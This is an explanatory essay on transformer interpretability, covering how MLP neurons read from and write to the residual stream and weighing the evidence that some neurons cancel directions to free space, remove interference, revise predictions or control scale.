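# Transformer neurons that manage the residual stream rather than represent features

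## What a neuron reads and writes in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would fit next. For each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds to it. Neurons, the small units inside the model's MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also known as feed-forward layers), add much of this. Research on neurons has mostly asked what property of the text each one responds to. That question suits some neurons poorly, because they appear to maintain the residual stream itself by cancelling something an earlier layer added, lowering the scores of certain tokens, or adjusting scale and attention.

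### The residual stream as a running sum

The vector at each position starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned for that token in training. Each layer then acts in two steps. First its attention heads gather information from the current and earlier positions and add the result to the vector. Then the MLP layer, which sees only the vector at its own position, adds a result of its own:

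x after attention = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x after the MLP = x after attention + (output of the MLP layer)

Neither step overwrites anything, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything that all earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through it. Layer 3's output is still part of the sum at layer 30 unless some component in between has added its negative.

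The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single entry need not mean anything, because rotating the whole stream, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, would give a model with exactly the same behaviour. So researchers describe directions in the stream rather than entries. The dot product of the stream x and a direction v measures how much of v the stream contains. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and it is large and positive when x points along v, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when x points the other way.

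### An ordinary neuron

A neuron has two weight vectors, each as long as the stream. The input weights, w_in, fix the direction it reads, and the output weights, w_out, fix the direction it writes:

activation = f(w_in · x)

contribution to the stream = activation × w_out

Here f is the activation function. The simplest one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, in a toy stream with three entries, x = (2, 0, −1), a neuron with w_in = (1, 0, 0) and w_out = (0, 0.5, 0) has a dot product of 2. ReLU leaves it at 2, so the neuron adds (0, 1, 0) and the stream becomes (2, 1, −1). If the first entry were −2, the neuron would add nothing. Many models use GELU or Swish instead, which are smooth variants of ReLU that dip slightly below zero for negative inputs.

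The output of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) relates this to a key-value memory, in which w_in is a key that matches some pattern and w_out is the value that the match retrieves. Because the activation is a single number and w_out is the same for every text, a neuron can only change how much of its one direction it writes.

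Unlike entries of the stream, neurons cannot be rotated among themselves without changing what the model computes, because f acts on each neuron separately. This makes neurons worth studying individually, since it gives some reason to expect training to align meaningful properties with single neurons, although it does not guarantee this.

### Gated neurons

Most recent open models use a more complicated neuron. Shazeer proposed it in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and it adds a second reading direction, the gate weights w_gate:

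contribution to the stream = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

This is SwiGLU, and replacing Swish with GELU gives GEGLU. Llama and OLMo use SwiGLU, while Gemma uses GEGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among other models that use SwiGLU.

The change matters because w_in · x no longer passes through f and can take either sign. An ordinary ReLU neuron can only add its output weights or stay silent. A gated one can add them or subtract them, depending on the context. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, also warn against treating Swish as if it were ReLU. For negative inputs Swish is a small negative number, never below about −0.28, and that is enough to flip the sign of the product. A gated neuron therefore has four ways to act:

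| w_gate · x | w_in · x | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | adds w_out, often strongly |
| positive | negative | subtracts w_out, often strongly |
| negative | positive | subtracts w_out, usually weakly |
| negative | negative | adds w_out, usually weakly |

Flipping the signs of w_in and w_out together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of either vector alone carries no information.

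### Normalization before each reading

The formulas so far leave out one step. Before a layer reads the stream, the model makes a rescaled copy, and the layer reads the copy while the stream itself goes on as it was. In layer normalization the model subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned constants γ and β:

LN(x) = γ × (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

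Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square (RMS) of the entries (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). The x in the neuron formulas is this rescaled copy. Researchers can fold the learned constants into the weights that follow, so the division is the main complication.

Because the stream is divided by its root mean square, a neuron responds to the share of the stream that lies along w_in, not the absolute amount. Suppose the stream has two entries, (1, 1). Its root mean square is 1, and a neuron that reads the first entry gets 1. If another component adds 6 to the second entry, the root mean square of (1, 7) is 5, and the same neuron gets 0.2, although the entry it reads hasn't changed. A component can thus weaken every other signal in the normalized stream by writing something large.

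The placement of the normalization also matters. *Transforming Rank* (2026) distinguishes normalization at the input of a layer, at its output, and on the stream itself after the addition. The original transformer used the last of these (post-norm), and most language models now use the first (pre-norm). Pre-norm, unlike post-norm, does not keep the length of the stream bounded, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes. As a result, according to *SiameseNorm* (2026), a deep layer gets an input of standard size but adds its output to a sum that has become very large, so its contribution counts for less.

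The growth can be very uneven across tokens. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) trained models that gained new blocks of layers during training. In the pre-norm version, the RMS at tokens that mark document boundaries rose from 119 to 425, while at regular tokens it rose only from 7.1 to 11.5. The exact figures belong to that unusual set-up, but an average over all tokens would have hidden most of this difference. Averaging could hide similar differences in any measurement of how neurons affect scale.

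### From the stream to token scores

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. The score, or logit, of a token is the dot product of the final stream with that token's u. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

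Since the final stream is a sum, each logit is a sum as well, and every neuron has its own direct share in it:

direct effect on a token's logit = activation × (w_out · u)

Models usually normalize once more before the unembedding, so these shares hold up to a common scale factor at each position. Computing w_out · u for every token in the vocabulary, without the activation, gives a ranked list of tokens. A positive activation promotes the tokens at the top of the list and suppresses those at the bottom. This method, called vocabulary projection, needs only the weights and no text. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that the vectors of single neurons often promote sets of tokens that people would recognise as a concept. They used this to cut the toxicity of text from GPT-2, an early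 OpenAI model, by almost half.

Vocabulary projection covers only the direct path from the neuron to the scores. For a neuron in the last MLP layer, that is the whole path, apart from the normalization. An early neuron may affect the scores mainly through later layers, so its token list can look like noise even when the neuron matters a great deal. Elhage and colleagues also found in 2021 that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves many dimensions where a neuron's output would barely show up in a vocabulary projection.

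### More features than dimensions

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input or of the expected continuation that the model represents, usually as a direction. One example is that the text is in French. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, the model uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them.

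Overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a small example. Three features lie in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, so any two directions of length 1 have a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which recovers the original values exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors add up to zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

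Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning rarely active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training finds this solution in a small network that has to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Ferrando and colleagues cite later work that found evidence of superposition in the early layers of a language model.

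Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues note another possible explanation, which is that two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to the neurons will also make each neuron respond to both. Superposition also implies that the residual stream is crowded, and this crowding first led researchers to suspect that some neurons clear space in it.

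### The neuron as a feature detector

Researchers usually explain a neuron by running the model over a large corpus, collecting the passages where the neuron's activation is highest, and naming what those passages have in common. If the passages are all in French, they call it a French neuron. They have also found neurons for German, Python code and much else. Bills and colleagues automated the naming by having GPT-4 describe the top passages of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

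One known problem with labeling a neuron from its top-activating passages is that they are a small, unrepresentative sample, and the neuron's middling activations may suggest a different reading. The larger problem is that the method ignores what the neuron writes, because the top passages depend on w_in (and w_gate) but not on w_out. Two neurons with the same input weights and opposite output weights would have the same top passages and get the same label, although one adds exactly what the other subtracts.

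Experiments show this gap. According to Ferrando and colleagues, a follow-up by Huang and colleagues found that the neurons Bills and colleagues had labelled had no causal influence over the concepts in their labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that standard automatic descriptions similarly fail to capture a feature's effect on the output. Descriptions based on vocabulary projection, or on the tokens whose scores rise when the feature is stimulated, captured this effect better, and combining input-based and output-based descriptions worked best overall.

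Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give an example of how far a neuron's reading and writing can diverge. They examined a gated neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights point to the token "again", while both of its reading vectors point to "minus again". From the weights, they expected the two readings to share a sign most of the time. But on a corpus of about 20 million tokens, 67.7% of the neuron's activations had a positive gate and a negative input reading, and the strongest of these mostly came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The weights matched the texts only when both readings were negative, which happened 17.3% of the time. In those texts "again" was often the right next word, as after "once", and the neuron raised its score. The usual list of strongest positive activations would have shown none of this.

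### Ablation and patching

To find out what a neuron does during a run, researchers change its activation and watch the output. Ablation replaces the activation with a neutral value. Patching replaces it with the value from a run on another text, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Putting a value from an altered prompt into a normal run shows what breaks the behaviour, and putting a normal value into an altered run shows what restores it. In ablation, the choice of neutral value matters. Zero is the simplest, but it has no special meaning for most activations, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that it typically puts the network in a state unlike any it met in training. The average activation over many texts disturbs the network less, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that it removes only what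 varies between texts. This test can therefore miss neurons that manage the residual stream, since replacing the activation of a neuron that wrote about the same amount at every token would change almost nothing. Later components can also compensate for a missing neuron, so a small change in the output is weak evidence that the neuron did little.

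## The claim that some neurons free space in the residual stream

The suspicion that some neurons clear space in the residual stream goes back to a short passage in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021). Most of the paper analyzes transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and it reports much less success in understanding MLPs. The passage is an aside about larger models and gives an argument but no counts or worked examples. Later researchers adopted its term for this role, "memory management".

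### The argument from crowding

Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until another layer cancels it, so Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory, or to bandwidth between layers. Token embeddings take up only a small fraction of these dimensions.

Many components compete for the remaining space in the residual stream. Take a 50-layer model whose stream has 1,000 dimensions and whose MLP layers have 4,000 neurons each, the usual ratio of four to one. By the end of layer 25, 100,000 neurons could have written to the stream, or 100 for every dimension. About as many neurons in the later layers may read from it. These ratios don't depend on the model's width, because each layer adds four neurons per dimension. Attention heads also read from and write to the stream, which adds to the demand for space.

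If space is this scarce, a model should predict better when something deletes information that no later layer needs, and training could produce neurons that do so. Elhage and colleagues claimed only to have seen "hints" of this, which were two patterns in the weights:

- In some neurons, the input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A neuron with a value near −1 writes roughly the negative of what it reads.
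- Some attention heads have large negative eigenvalues and attend mainly to the present token. A head multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix before writing it. A negative eigenvalue means that some direction comes out of this matrix reversed. Leaving normalization aside, a head that attends only to the present token would remove that direction completely if the eigenvalue were −1, and halve it if it were −0.5. A head that attended to another token would subtract that token's content instead.

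In 2021, the only evidence for this claim came from model weights. Researchers have since counted the opposed neurons in many models, and others have measured erasure in a four-layer model while it ran.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that these mechanisms may delete information only in some cases. A neuron that frees space should act whenever the leftover direction is present, because the leftover is useless in every context. A different neuron might remove the "river" sense of the word "bank" once the text turns out to be about loans. It would also cancel a direction, but only in certain contexts and as part of computing what the text means. Both neurons could have strongly opposed input and output weights.

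### Sharing space instead of clearing it

The ratio of 100 to 1 overstates the crowding. Most neurons write little or nothing on most tokens, so the demand for space at each token depends on how many are active there, and several active neurons may write along the same direction. Superposition eases the crowding further. Elhage and colleagues knew this, and their example has the neurons communicating in superposition. Still, these points weaken the inference that something must delete information because there are many neurons per dimension.

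Leftover features add noise to readings of other features. For a rough estimate, suppose k features are active at a token, each with strength 1 and each along a random direction in a stream of n dimensions. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√n, with either sign, so the overlaps partly cancel when added. The noise in a reading of any one feature is then about √(k/n). With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, the noise is about 0.16, against a signal of 1. With 400 active features, it is about 0.31.

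So there is no point at which the stream is full. Each leftover makes every later reading slightly noisier, and a model would have to delete three quarters of the active features to halve the noise. Strength matters much more than number, because the noise depends on the squares of the strengths. One leftover of strength 10 adds as much noise as 100 leftovers of strength 1. If neurons free space at all, one would expect them to remove a few large leftovers and leave the rest. These numbers are only a guide, because features in trained models do not point in random directions, and training can move features that often occur together further apart.

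Theoretical work suggests that many features can share the same space, but only up to a limit. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs networks of width d that compute with roughly d^1.5 yes-or-no features, as long as few are active at once. For a width of 10,000, that would be on the order of a million features, ignoring logarithmic factors. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves what it describes as the first lower bounds on the resources such computation requires. Space is therefore finite, but a model can need far less of it than its number of neurons suggests.

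### Drowning old information

A model may also get rid of old information by adding larger vectors to the residual stream. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured the norm (the length) of the stream in a range of models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. After normalization, a vector that layer 5 wrote and no later layer changed would be about a fifth as large at layer 41.

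Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation, which they call only a guess, is that normalization makes it easier to drown out old information with larger new information than to delete it. To cancel a direction exactly, a layer must subtract the amount that is in the stream, but it receives only a rescaled copy, so it would have to predict the scale. Writing new information 4.5% larger doesn't require that prediction. A few components could amplify any old information that has to survive. Heimersheim and Turner also found that the attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, which suggests that training built at least part of the growth into the weights.

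A result in one of Heimersheim and Turner's own appendices weakens the interpretation that growth in the residual stream's norm drowns out old information. For each layer to lengthen the stream by 4.5%, its output would have to be about 30% as long as the stream if it were perpendicular to the stream, but only 4.5% as long if it pointed along it. Heimersheim and Turner found that perpendicular outputs of the observed size would produce far less growth than observed. The layers must therefore be writing partly along the stream, which strengthens some of what is already there. Information outside the strengthened directions does fade, but the growth in the norm alone does not show how much of the old information that is.

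Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that the stream also grew rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B, but that the layers' outputs grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the size of the outputs stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Because the outputs in most of the second half were small relative to the stream and pointed partly along it, those layers could not obscure much of what earlier layers had written.

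The norm does not always grow, and in some models from EleutherAI, an open research group, it fell with depth. This surprised Heimersheim and Turner because a falling norm requires layers to cancel part of the stream despite normalization. They suggest that these models may have learned to predict the scale well enough to delete information at least approximately. So drowning out information is another way for a model to deal with what it no longer needs, but it does not rule out deletion.

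### What happens when a model gets more room

If space is scarce, a larger stream should help. This is hard to test in an ordinary transformer, because every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it must also grow. In a model shaped like GPT-2 medium, doubling the stream doubles the number of parameters and raises the computation by about 94%. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (Mak and Flanigan, 2025) avoids this problem by making the stream at each token a matrix instead of a vector. Layers store a vector in the matrix under a learned key and retrieve it with a matching key. Longer keys enlarge the stream without changing the main computation, so doubling the stream adds less than 1% to parameters and computation.

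They trained six such models at the scale of GPT-2 small, with streams from 384 to 4,096 entries, and the loss (the error in predicting the next token) fell with each increase in stream size. The model with 4,096 entries needed 25% fewer tokens to reach the final loss of the model with 768, the stream size of GPT-2 small. With streams of equal size, the new design performed about the same as an ordinary transformer, with a training loss of 3.42 against 3.43. The larger stream therefore probably produced the gain, which is decent evidence that stream size limits small models.

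A larger residual stream reduces overlap between features, so it would help a model whether its neurons deleted nothing or already deleted as much as they usefully could. The benefit of a larger stream therefore does not show that neurons in ordinary models delete anything. The results consist of losses, training compute and test scores, which do not show what individual neurons were doing. A more direct test would be to count cancelling neurons as the stream grows. If they exist to free space, a model with more room should have fewer of them, or weaker ones.

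Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, came closer to the question by building deletion into the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, a layer that has to replace an old value must work out that value and write the difference. In their design, each attention or MLP layer chooses a direction k (of length 1), a target value v and a step size β between 0 and 2, and the update does the subtraction:

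new x = x + β × (v − k · x) × k

If the stream contains 3 along k, the target is 1 and β is 1, the layer adds −2 along k and the stream ends up with exactly 1. Everything perpendicular to k stays as it was. As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained models without the subtraction, so that the layer simply added β × v along k. They also tried a stream with four values for each of the usual entries. The losses on unseen text, for models of about 124 million parameters, were:

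| Model | With erasing | Without erasing |
|---|---|---|
| Stream of normal size | 2.8482 | 2.8608 |
| Stream four times as large | 2.8329 | 2.8406 |
| Ordinary transformer, for comparison | – | 2.8543 |

Erasing helped in both cases, though less in the larger stream (0.0077 against 0.0126), as expected if part of the benefit came from saving space. But Zhang and colleagues trained each model only once, and differences this small could easily change with another random initialization. Compared with the ordinary transformer, built-in erasing gained only 0.0061 at normal stream size and 0.0014 in a model about three times as large. Either ordinary layers already cancel well enough, or little cancelling is needed. The design also erases only along the direction that the layer is about to write, so it is better at replacing a value than at clearing out unneeded information.

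### Four jobs for a cancelling neuron

Freeing space is thus one of several reasons why a neuron might write the negative of what it reads. At least four are plausible:

| Job | What the neuron cancels | What the model gains |
|---|---|---|
| Freeing space | information that no later layer needs | less noise in later readings |
| Removing interference | a false reading due to overlap between features | a correct reading of that feature |
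| Revising a prediction | an earlier guess that no longer fits the context | a better guess |
| Controlling scale | a large part of the stream, whatever it represents | more weight for everything else after normalization |

The first two are easy to confuse because leftovers do their harm through interference. With a leftover, the cancelled signal is a feature that some layer wrote and that is no longer needed, while with interference it is a by-product of superposition that no layer wrote as a feature.

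Hänni and colleagues explain why a model would need to remove interference even if it had no leftovers. In their theory, a feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and a network represents it with interference ε if some direction gives a reading within ε of the true value on every input. A layer that computes new features from slightly wrong readings produces readings with larger errors, and these errors can grow exponentially over many layers. They therefore add error-correction layers, which output the same features with less interference. Alternating these with computing layers makes very deep computations possible, but uses half of the layers for error correction.

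Their networks have no residual stream, so each layer's output replaces its input. A transformer layer would instead have to write the correction, which is the clean value minus the noisy one. Suppose features A and B overlap by 0.15, and only A is active, with strength 1. A reading along B's direction gives 0.15, even though B is absent. If a neuron subtracts 0.15 along that direction, B reads 0 and A still reads about 0.98. But when B is present, the layer must leave it in place. Ignoring normalization, a pair of ReLU neurons can do both. One subtracts whatever it reads along B. The other activates only when the reading exceeds 0.5 and adds back twice the excess. A reading of 0.15 then ends at 0, while a reading of 1 ends at 1 − 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. Viewed alone, the first neuron looks exactly like one that deletes B to free space. Only the pair together removes weak readings and keeps strong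 ones, whereas a neuron that frees space would mainly remove strong ones.

It is unclear whether real models do this. Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to GPT-2 small's activations barely change its output, as if later layers corrected them. Hänni and colleagues cite this as weak evidence. Their theory also assumes sparse yes-or-no features and describes what happens as networks become very large. They acknowledge that this way of looking at neural networks may be mistaken.

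Revising a prediction differs from both of these because the cancelled information affects the output and is wrong or out of date. An early layer may raise the score of a common continuation based on the last word alone, and a later layer may lower it after attention has brought in the rest of the sentence. This is one form of the conditional deletion that Elhage and colleagues allowed for. It would happen even in a stream with unlimited space, because a wrong guess would still make the output worse.

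Layers often write against the stream, but measurements of whole layers do not establish why. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it was added to, in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The similarity was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for a stretch after that, and largely negative for the rest of the first half, then turned positive around the middle. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The sign changed between 56% and 75% of the way through the model in all but one of their 36 combinations of model and task.

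The timing loosely fits the crowding argument, since a direction in the middle of the model has many neurons before and after it, while near the end few layers are left to read the stream. It fits the revision of output predictions less well. Csordás and colleagues also applied the unembedding to the stream at every layer, to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions began to approach the final ones at about the point where the layers stopped writing against the stream. So during the main period of refining the prediction, the layers on average strengthen what is already in the stream. Single neurons may still revise predictions during this period, because an average over a layer hides them. Csordás and colleagues also warn that superposition makes it doubtful whether a negative value means that a feature is being erased, and that a layer which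 erases one thing and writes another gets a single blended value.

A negative cosine similarity may also have more to do with the stream's length than with its content. A neuron that subtracts from the stream's largest component makes every other signal stronger after normalization, whether or not that component represents something the model has finished using. But writing against the stream does not always shorten it. An output 30% as long as the stream shortens it only when their cosine similarity is below −0.15, because the part of the output perpendicular to the stream adds length. Llama's stream can therefore keep growing through layers that write against it.

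Scale control should be easiest where the length of the stream is predictable. The clearest case is the first position in a text, when it always holds the same start marker. That position has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its stream is the same in every text. Training can therefore fit the exact amount to subtract, and any cancelling there is unrelated to the text's content. Heimersheim and Turner saw the norm follow an irregular curve at such positions and suspect that this predictability is the reason.

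## How a neuron cancels a direction

In all of these jobs, the neuron measures how much of some direction the stream contains and writes a negative amount of that direction. In the examples below, u is a direction of length 1.

### One neuron, one direction

Suppose the stream contains 2u, where u is a unit vector, and a ReLU neuron has input weights u and output weights −0.8u. Ignoring normalization, the neuron reads 2, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the neuron writes 2 × (−0.8u) = −1.6u. This leaves 0.4u in the stream. Everything perpendicular to u stays the same because the neuron reads and writes only along u.

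With output weights of −u, the neuron would remove all of u. With −2u it would overshoot and leave an equal amount in the opposite direction, and with −0.01u it would remove only 1%. The cosine similarity between the input and output weights is −1 in all three cases because it measures only their directions. The amount removed also depends on their lengths, so the dot product of w_in and w_out is a better measure of strength.

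If the stream contains −2u instead, the neuron reads −2, ReLU turns this into 0, and the neuron writes nothing. Removing u whether its coefficient is positive or negative takes a second neuron with both vectors reversed, which reads −u and writes 0.8u. The first neuron is enough for a feature whose coefficient is never negative.

Normalization changes how much of u the neuron cancels, because the layer reads a rescaled copy of the stream but writes to the stream itself. If normalization divides the stream by 4, the neuron reads 0.5 instead of 2, writes −0.4u and leaves 1.6u. The weights that removed 80% of u now remove 20%, and if the stream doubles in size, they remove 10%. In a model whose stream grows with depth, a late neuron therefore needs larger weights than an early one to remove the same share.

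A very large direction is hard to delete for a further reason, which is that it raises the root mean square that the model divides by. Take a stream with 4,096 entries, and let everything in it other than u have a root mean square of 1. The neuron with output weights −0.8u then removes the following:

| Amount of u in the stream | Amount the neuron reads | Share of u removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 80% |
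| 64 | 45.3 | 57% |
| 640 | 63.7 | 8% |

The reading cannot exceed 64, the square root of 4,096, so this neuron can remove at most 51.2u. Output weights of about −10u would clear the 640u but would also turn 2u into −18u. A ReLU neuron of this kind can therefore clear a huge direction accurately only if the direction's size is predictable, as it is at a start marker.

### Deletion spread over several neurons

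A layer can delete a direction completely although none of its neurons looks like a deleter. Let r and s be two more directions of length 1, perpendicular to u and to each other. Take four ReLU neurons with these weights:

w_in = (u + √3 r) / 2

w_out = −(u + √3 s) / 2, with −s in place of s for two of the four

All these vectors have length 1. If the stream contains 2u, each neuron reads 1 and writes −0.5u plus some amount of s. The s parts cancel in pairs, and the u parts add up to −2u, which cancels the 2u in the stream. Yet each neuron's input and output weights have a cosine similarity of only −0.25. Gerstner and Schütze count a neuron's output as opposing its input only when this similarity is below −0.5, so they would not class any of these four as a depletion neuron, their term for neurons that reduce what they read.

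Deletion can be spread across many more neurons. With weights of length 1, full deletion takes 20 neurons with a cosine similarity of −0.05 each, or 100 neurons with −0.01, provided that all of them are active and their side effects cancel. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream, an MLP layer has about 16,000 neurons, and two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016. A neuron's similarity of −0.01 would therefore be indistinguishable from chance.

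The disadvantage of spreading is that the neurons also respond to r. If the stream contains r with strength 1 as well as 2u, each of the four neurons reads 1.87 instead of 1, and together they remove 3.73u, almost twice the right amount. The layer can correct for this by pairing neurons again, so that the four cover all combinations of +r or −r with +s or −s. Two of them then read 1.87 and two read 0.13, so the group removes 2u as intended. But once r is stronger than about 1.15, two of the neurons output zero and the group removes too much again. Spread deletion is therefore accurate only when the other content in the stream stays within a limited range, or when there are more neurons to balance it.

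### A test for the whole layer

Because of this, a test for deletion should look at the layer as a whole. Let F(x) be everything the layer adds to the stream x. The test adds a small extra amount ε of u to the stream before the layer and measures how much the layer's output changes along u:

derivative along u = (u · F(x + εu) − u · F(x)) / ε

A value of −1 means the layer removes all of the extra amount. At −0.8 a fifth of it remains, at 0 the layer doesn't change it, and a positive value means the layer increases it. The first neuron above gives −0.8, or −0.2 when normalization divides by 4. The group of four gives −1, with each neuron contributing −0.25.

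A derivative of −1 shows that the layer has removed the information about how much u came in, but not necessarily u itself. A layer that always left exactly 3u behind, however much came in, would also give −1. If every text had exactly 2u before the layer, a layer that always wrote −2u would remove all of it but give a derivative of 0. So it helps to also measure the amount of u before and after the layer.

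Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, used such derivatives to study what each layer does to the output of the layer before it. In five of seven model families, they found that the outputs of neighbouring layers partly oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. They also showed that this opposition is a response to the previous layer's output. When they doubled that output in the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output.

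Patrawala and colleagues then computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives for all pairs of directions, in Llama 3.1 8B. Eigenvectors of this matrix with real eigenvalues are directions that the layer shrinks or stretches without turning. But *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues of such matrices, averaged over inputs, come in complex pairs, which means that layers also rotate directions into one another. Patrawala and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the Jacobian with its transpose. This guarantees real eigenvalues and preserves the derivative of the layer's output along any direction with respect to its input along that same direction.

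About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Patrawala and colleagues then picked the fifty eigenvectors that carried most of the previous layer's output. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues of these fifty formed two clusters, one near −1 (full deletion) and one near +0.5. Where the layers did not oppose each other, they formed a single peak at 0. Patrawala and colleagues inferred that a layer writes several candidate features and the next one removes those that do not fit the context, but they note that they did not test this explicitly.

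Their analysis lacked a comparison with directions that the layer would not be expected to cancel. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) repeated it on the same model and texts, using the previous layer's output at a different token. The two clusters appeared again, with 41% of eigenvalues below −0.75, compared with 37% for the token's own output. The average derivative was −0.34 along the token's own output, −0.35 along the other token's output and −0.31 along a random direction. On average, the layer therefore opposes a random direction almost as strongly as it opposes the previous layer's output.

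I think this is a serious problem for the propose-and-reject reading, and it affects any use of the derivative test. A value of −0.3 along a feature's direction is not evidence of targeted deletion if random directions give the same value.

Even a strongly negative value needs to be compared with the values for random directions, because the value varies a great deal from one direction to another. In every gated model that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured, at least one random direction in twenty had a derivative of −0.77 or lower across the MLP layer. Their tests do not rule out the deletion of particular features, because they used whole layer outputs without breaking them down into features.

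### Gated neurons and conditional deletion

In a gated neuron, two readings multiply each other, so the result depends on whether the gate reads the same direction as the input weights. Suppose first that it does, with w_gate = w_in = u and w_out = −0.5u. To keep the numbers round, the gate function here is ReLU (Swish gives somewhat smaller values):

| Amount of u in the stream | Gate × input | Neuron writes | Left in the stream |
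|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5u | 0.5u |
| 2 | 4 | −2u | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | −8u | −4u |

The amount removed grows with the square of the amount present, so the cancellation is exact at only one strength. Between 0 and 2, the remainder never exceeds 0.5u, so in that range the neuron mainly limits how much of the direction is left rather than removing all of it.

The derivative test is unreliable for this neuron because a little extra u raises both the gate and the input reading. The derivative is −2 at strength 2, where the neuron removes all of u, and −1 at strength 1, where half of u remains. A more reliable test compares the layer's output with all of u present and with all of it removed, then divides the difference by the amount of u. This gives the correct values, −1 at strength 2 and −0.5 at strength 1. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the response to a previous layer's output the same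 way.

Now suppose that the gate reads a direction g perpendicular to u, and that the gate reading is 2. The neuron writes 2 × (amount of u) × (−0.5u), which cancels the u in the stream. It turns both 2u and −2u into 0, which took two ReLU neurons. If the gate reading is 0, the neuron does nothing. If it is 1, the neuron removes half of u, and if it is 4, it overshoots. The fraction removed depends on the context, not on the amount of u.

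This is the conditional deletion that Elhage and colleagues had in mind. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron that does this a conditional depletion neuron. In their example, u stands for the prediction that the next word is "review" and g for the expectation of a verb. The neuron removes "review" only when the model expects a verb. Across many texts, the derivative along u would be strongly negative where the gate is on and near zero elsewhere. For a neuron that frees space, the derivative should instead be negative wherever the leftover occurs.

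A ReLU neuron can also delete u conditionally, depending on another direction g, if the model adds a learned constant before the activation function, as many older models do. With input weights u + 3g, a constant of −3 and output weights −u, the neuron removes any positive amount of u when g has strength 1. When g is absent, it outputs zero unless the strength of u exceeds 3. But if g has strength 2, the neuron writes an extra −3u whether or not u is present. A gated neuron avoids this because it multiplies its gate by its input reading, so its output is zero when that reading is zero.

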